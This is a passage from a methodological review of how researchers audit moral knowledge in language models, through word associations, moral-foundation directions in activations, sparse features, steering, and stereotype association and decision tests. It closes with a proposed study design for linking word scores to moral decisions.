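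The gap means that an auditor cannot use ratings and associations interchangeably. A rating task names a property, so the model can draw on what it has learned about how people see the word, whereas an association task shows what the model produces when no property is named. A model might seldom answer *betrayal* with a feeling and still rate the word as highly emotional. Odd associations alone are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a piece of moral knowledge, which ratings test better. Associations seem better suited to predicting what a model will bring up in open-ended writing, though that link also needs testing. If a model's results on both tests differ from the human norm in the same direction, they are stronger evidence of a real difference than either result alone.

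Chlapanis and colleagues don't show how large the gap is for moral words, because they average their results for morality with those for emotion, thought and polarity. Their morality rating also measures whether a word relates to morality, not whether the thing it names is good.

### Directions for the five foundations

Other researchers have measured moral content in the activations directly. The team behind *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* studied seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each with and without instruction tuning, which makes 14 in all. They looked for a direction for each foundation as follows:

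1. They took an established set of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, for a total of over 200 per foundation. It also expanded a set about breaches of social convention that are not immoral.
2. They ran each description through the model and recorded the activations at the last token.
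3. For each foundation and each layer, they subtracted the average for the social conventions from the average for the foundation, and scaled the result to a length of 1.
4. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral foundation. A post's score is the position of its activations along the direction.

In the seven untuned models, posts about a foundation scored higher on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Separation was clearest for authority and weakest for loyalty. These gaps are too small to justify the team's description of the directions as highly separable. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a gap of 0.71 means that a random moral post outscores a random non-moral one about 69% of the time, and a gap of 0.16 means about 55%, where chance is 50%. The team also reported each result for the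 layer with the widest gap, which inflates the figures. The directions carry over only weakly from short invented descriptions to real posts.

The directions could also reflect unpleasantness. To check this, the team scored the descriptions with the sentiment program VADER and found that the moral ones were not consistently more negative than those about conventions. But VADER scores wording, so it can miss how unpleasant a calmly worded account of cruelty is to read.

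The directions existed before tuning, but tuning changed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it widened the gap for care by 0.35, and the share of layers in which the moral posts were on the wrong side of the non-moral ones fell from a third to 4%. In Qwen2.5 7B, tuning narrowed the gap for all five foundations. An auditor therefore can't assume that tuning left a model's internals unchanged, even if they suspect it only made the model's vocabulary more polite.

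The team also measured how well the models separated posts about one foundation from posts about another. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the rest in 12. This pattern does not match the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. It looks somewhat more like the taxonomy of Landy and Bartels, whose participants set purity apart and grouped fairness, loyalty and authority together, though they also put care in that group.

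These distances may help explain why *betrayal* scored most strongly on fairness in the association network of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In the same model's activations, fairness, loyalty and authority were all within 0.29 of one another, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. A model that barely separates loyalty from fairness could easily link *betrayal* with *cheating*. This is the closest match so far between a word test and a model's internals, but it is only suggestive, because the distances come from whole posts and not from the word *betrayal*.

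### Sparse features and steering

A single direction can mix several properties. To break the directions down, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations *h* as a sum of a few learned directions:

*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Two of the tuned models had about 131,000 features, with 64 active at a time. The team picked the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to a foundation's direction, found the web texts that activated them most, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the texts had in common. Human annotators checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

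Some features fit their moral foundation well, such as a care feature in Llama that responds to graphic descriptions of suffering. Others fit poorly, including an authority feature that responds to mentions of assistants and a fairness feature that responds to the quality of scientific studies. The search found no clear example for loyalty. Most features seem to track subjects associated with a foundation rather than approval or disapproval, which is also the main weakness of moral word lists.

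The team then tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They added a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations,

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

and gave the model the MFQ-2, the newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The largest push was 20% of the usual length of the activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation rose or fell almost in a straight line with the size of the push. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team tried every layer and chose the one with the steepest slope among those where a straight line fitted well.

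Judging by the average slopes, the largest push moved scores by about half a point on the five-point scale in the tuned Mistral 7B, about 0.3 points in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and only 0.03 points in the untuned Mistral. Pushing along the ten sparse features together had a steeper slope in 17 of 20 cases. The pushes did little harm to general knowledge in the models tested. Accuracy on a standard exam fell by at most 2.25 percentage points for the foundation directions and 3.45 for the sparse features.

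Pushing the models away from authority and toward care also changed their answers to a questionnaire from a different theory of values. The answers changed as the theory predicts in 64 of 84 cases, but the models' descriptions of their own politics changed as predicted in only 4 of 14.

Such interventions are stronger evidence than correlations. Kozlowski and colleagues changed a model's choice of adjectives by moving a word's embedding, and Cho and colleagues changed a model's moral ratings by reversing its moral direction. Three teams have therefore found that moral or evaluative content inside a model influences its answers. But the steering experiments again measured answers to questionnaires, whose relation to models' behaviour is doubtful. The slopes also cover only the foundation the team was trying to change. Since loyalty and authority are hard to tell apart in these models, steering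 a model toward one may well raise its score on the other.

### Six directions with something in common

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson studied six moral foundations, including liberty, in three untuned OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from handwritten examples.

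For each foundation and layer, a linear probe learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. A probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds the results. The weights form a direction. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the foundations' directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic).

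Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the foundations separately but with a shared moral component. The foundations are clearly separate, since identical directions would have a cosine of 1, but the nature of the shared component is less clear. It could reflect emotion, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional and the study did not test emotional but non-moral contrasts. The non-moral contrasts it did test, such as tense and topic, have no reason to share a component, whereas all six foundations are kinds of right and wrong. Six kinds of illness or sport would have been a fairer comparison, and they would probably share a component too.

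The cosines also depend heavily on the method. When all the non-moral contrasts used the same pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the figure for morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations* computes every steering direction by subtracting the same average for social conventions, so the directions are probably more similar than the foundations themselves.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether six foundations formed the theory's individualizing and binding groups, counting liberty as individualizing. The test measured whether cosines were higher within the groups than between them, and the result was compared with every other way of splitting the foundations into two groups of three. Only ten such splits exist, so the *p*-value can't fall below 0.10, and the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. In the smallest model, the predicted split never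 ranked higher than fourth in any layer. This is no evidence for the grouping, though a weak version of it could still exist.

### Where the two studies conflict

Neither study found the predicted grouping. Their results also partly agree on loyalty and authority, which had the highest cosine (0.33) in the layer that Reblitz-Richardson reports in most detail. The results conflict on two other points.

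In most of the 14 models, care and sanctity were separate from the other foundations and usually from each other. But in OLMo they were the most stable pair, falling into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers. The two studies also differ on how distinct the foundations are. Loyalty and authority almost merged in the 14 models but were far apart in OLMo, with a cosine of 0.33.

The second conflict may come from measuring different things. Even when the directions for two foundations differ, the scores of real posts along them can overlap, because one post can concern both foundations. For example, a post about a disobedient soldier concerns both loyalty and authority. The invented sentence pairs overlap less because each was written for one foundation. This also helps explain why the probes reached up to 100% accuracy on sentence pairs, while the separation on Reddit posts was modest.

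The conflict over care and sanctity is harder to explain. The studies used different models, sentences and ways of reading the activations, any of which could be responsible. One of Reblitz-Richardson's checks suggests that the sentences matter a great deal. It used a second set of directions in the 7-billion-parameter model, derived from 30 descriptions of wrongdoing in the original set that the other team had expanded. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, whereas directions for different foundations, derived from the original sentence pairs by the same method, had an average cosine of 0.41.

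A direction for care was thus more similar to a direction for fairness from the same sentences than to a direction for care from different sentences, which is poor convergent validity. Reblitz-Richardson reads the result more favourably because all the cosines are positive and well above what random directions would give, and because five descriptions per foundation are too few for a precise estimate. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat a direction from one set of sentences as the model's representation of care until a second set gives a similar one.

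### From single words to directions

Both studies start from sentences, whereas the word tests start from single words, and neither study compares a model's own moral scores for words with its internal directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations* describes a check of whether the sparse features lie close to the embeddings of MFD 2.0 words, but this would link the features to the lexicon's categories, not to the model's associations or ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues used single words, but these were general rather than specifically moral.

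The missing study would need an open model and a few hundred moral words. For each word, researchers would collect three numbers:

- the moral score from the model's own association network;
- the model's rating of the word as right or wrong;
- the position of the word's activations along a moral direction, averaged over neutral sentences such as "They talked about betrayal."

A simple correlation between the association scores and the activation scores would show little, because words like *murder* will score as very bad on both, as they do in people's ratings. A partial correlation that controls for people's moral ratings can test whether the words whose associations depart from human norms are also the ones whose activations do. Suppose that the association and activation scores correlate at 0.6, and that each correlates with people's ratings at 0.7. The partial correlation is then (0.6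 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22. Most of the agreement would come from what the model shares with people, and only a little from the ways it differs from them, which are what an audit is meant to find.

Schiekiera and colleagues' associations would be a convenient starting point, because they come from eight open models whose activations anyone can measure. Researchers should build the moral direction from at least two independent sets of sentences, because the direction depends heavily on the sentences used. They should also control for valence, as with any moral score.

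### Associations and decisions about social groups

The best-known test of whether associations predict behaviour concerns stereotypes. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, by Bai, Wang and colleagues, began with models that look fair when questioned openly. On a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped guesses, GPT-4 replied to 94 to 100% of questions, depending on the group, that they could not be answered.

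They then gave eight models two less direct tests, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the association test, adapted from a test for people, the model matches each word in a list with one of two groups. A score of 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, −1 means it always does the reverse, and 0 means it has no preference. In the decision test, the model writes profiles of two people from different groups and then makes a decision about them, such as which task to give each person. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral. The team ran each test 50 times for each model and stereotype.

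The average was 0.243 for associations and 0.647 for decisions, so the models followed the stereotype in about 65% of their decisions. The averages hide large differences between stereotypes:

| Stereotype | Associations (neutral: 0) | Decisions (neutral: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Disability | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gender and careers | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Judaism | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Asian people | −0.03 | 0.78 |
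| Arabs and Muslims | −0.11 | 0.75 |
| Sexuality | −0.12 | 0.43 |

Bai and colleagues report that their association test predicts decisions better than an embedding-based measure does, but this does not necessarily make it a good predictor. Across the 21 stereotypes, the correlation between average association and decision scores is practically zero, at about −0.10. The most biased decisions were about Asian people, for whom the models showed almost no biased associations. The correlation across the eight models was also weak, at about 0.3. Llama 2 7B had the lowest association score, 0.03, and the second-highest decision score, 0.67, though it refused many of the requests.

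The averages could hide a relation between association scores and decisions within each stereotype. Each stereotype has its own decision task, and some tasks may produce lopsided answers for reasons unrelated to associations. But an auditor who looked for biased decisions in the stereotypes with the highest association scores would have checked the wrong stereotypes.

Some individual scores were also unstable. GPT-4's association score for Arabs and Muslims was 0.56 in a pilot study, −1 in the main study, and 0.21 and 0.12 with two other prompt wordings. The overall average for the eight models was much steadier, ranging from 0.235 to 0.306 across four wordings.

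Another weakness of the association test is that it makes the model match every word with one of two groups. A model that has learned the stereotype may follow it because that is the expected answer, whether or not the stereotype affects its other answers. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about current models.

### A design for moral concepts

None of these studies tests whether moral word associations predict moral decisions. Jung and colleagues came closest when they compared models' questionnaire scores with the advice those models gave on dilemmas, and they found no useful agreement. With 16 models, though, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.65.

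The design of Bai and colleagues can't simply be copied, because moral concepts have no neutral point. A fair model should associate Asian and white people with good words equally often, but nobody would want it to associate *loyalty* and *betrayal* with good words equally often. The yardstick has to be a human population, and the quantity to predict is how far the model's decisions depart from that population's. A suitable study could work like this:

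1. **Choose the concepts in advance.** About 85 concepts would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. They should include words on which models and people agree as well as words on which they differ.
2. **Measure the word scores.** Collect associations and ratings from each model with several prompts, and subtract the scores of a human sample. Drop words whose difference from people changes sign when the prompt changes.
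3. **Write decisions that turn on each concept.** For *loyalty*, a user might ask whether to report a friend who has been padding his expenses. The text should not contain the word *loyalty* or its common associates, or the decision task becomes another word test.
4. **Make the options compete.** The model should have to choose between two defensible courses of action. If it can approve of both, it probably will.
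5. **Ask the same people.** The human sample should make the same decisions, so that both differences refer to one population.
6. **Compare with simpler methods.** The word scores should predict the differences in decisions better than valence ratings do, and better than asking the model outright how much loyalty matters.

Even a careful study might find little, because most real decisions involve more than one concept. Reblitz-Richardson also derived directions for 15 kinds of dilemma, such as care against authority. On average, only about 12% of the variance of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane defined by its two foundations' directions, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations. The rest may reflect the conflict itself, or just the more narrative style of the dilemmas. If much of it reflects the conflict, measuring how a model represents *loyalty* and *honesty* separately won't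 show which one prevails when the model is asked about a friend who has been padding his expenses. The study should therefore include some decisions that involve only one concept, such as whether to keep a harmless promise, and analyse them separately.

With open models, researchers could also push the activations along the direction for a concept and measure how the word scores and the model's decisions change. If both changed by similar amounts relative to their usual spread, the same representation would probably influence both. If only the word scores changed, the word test would be measuring something that the model doesn't use when it gives advice.
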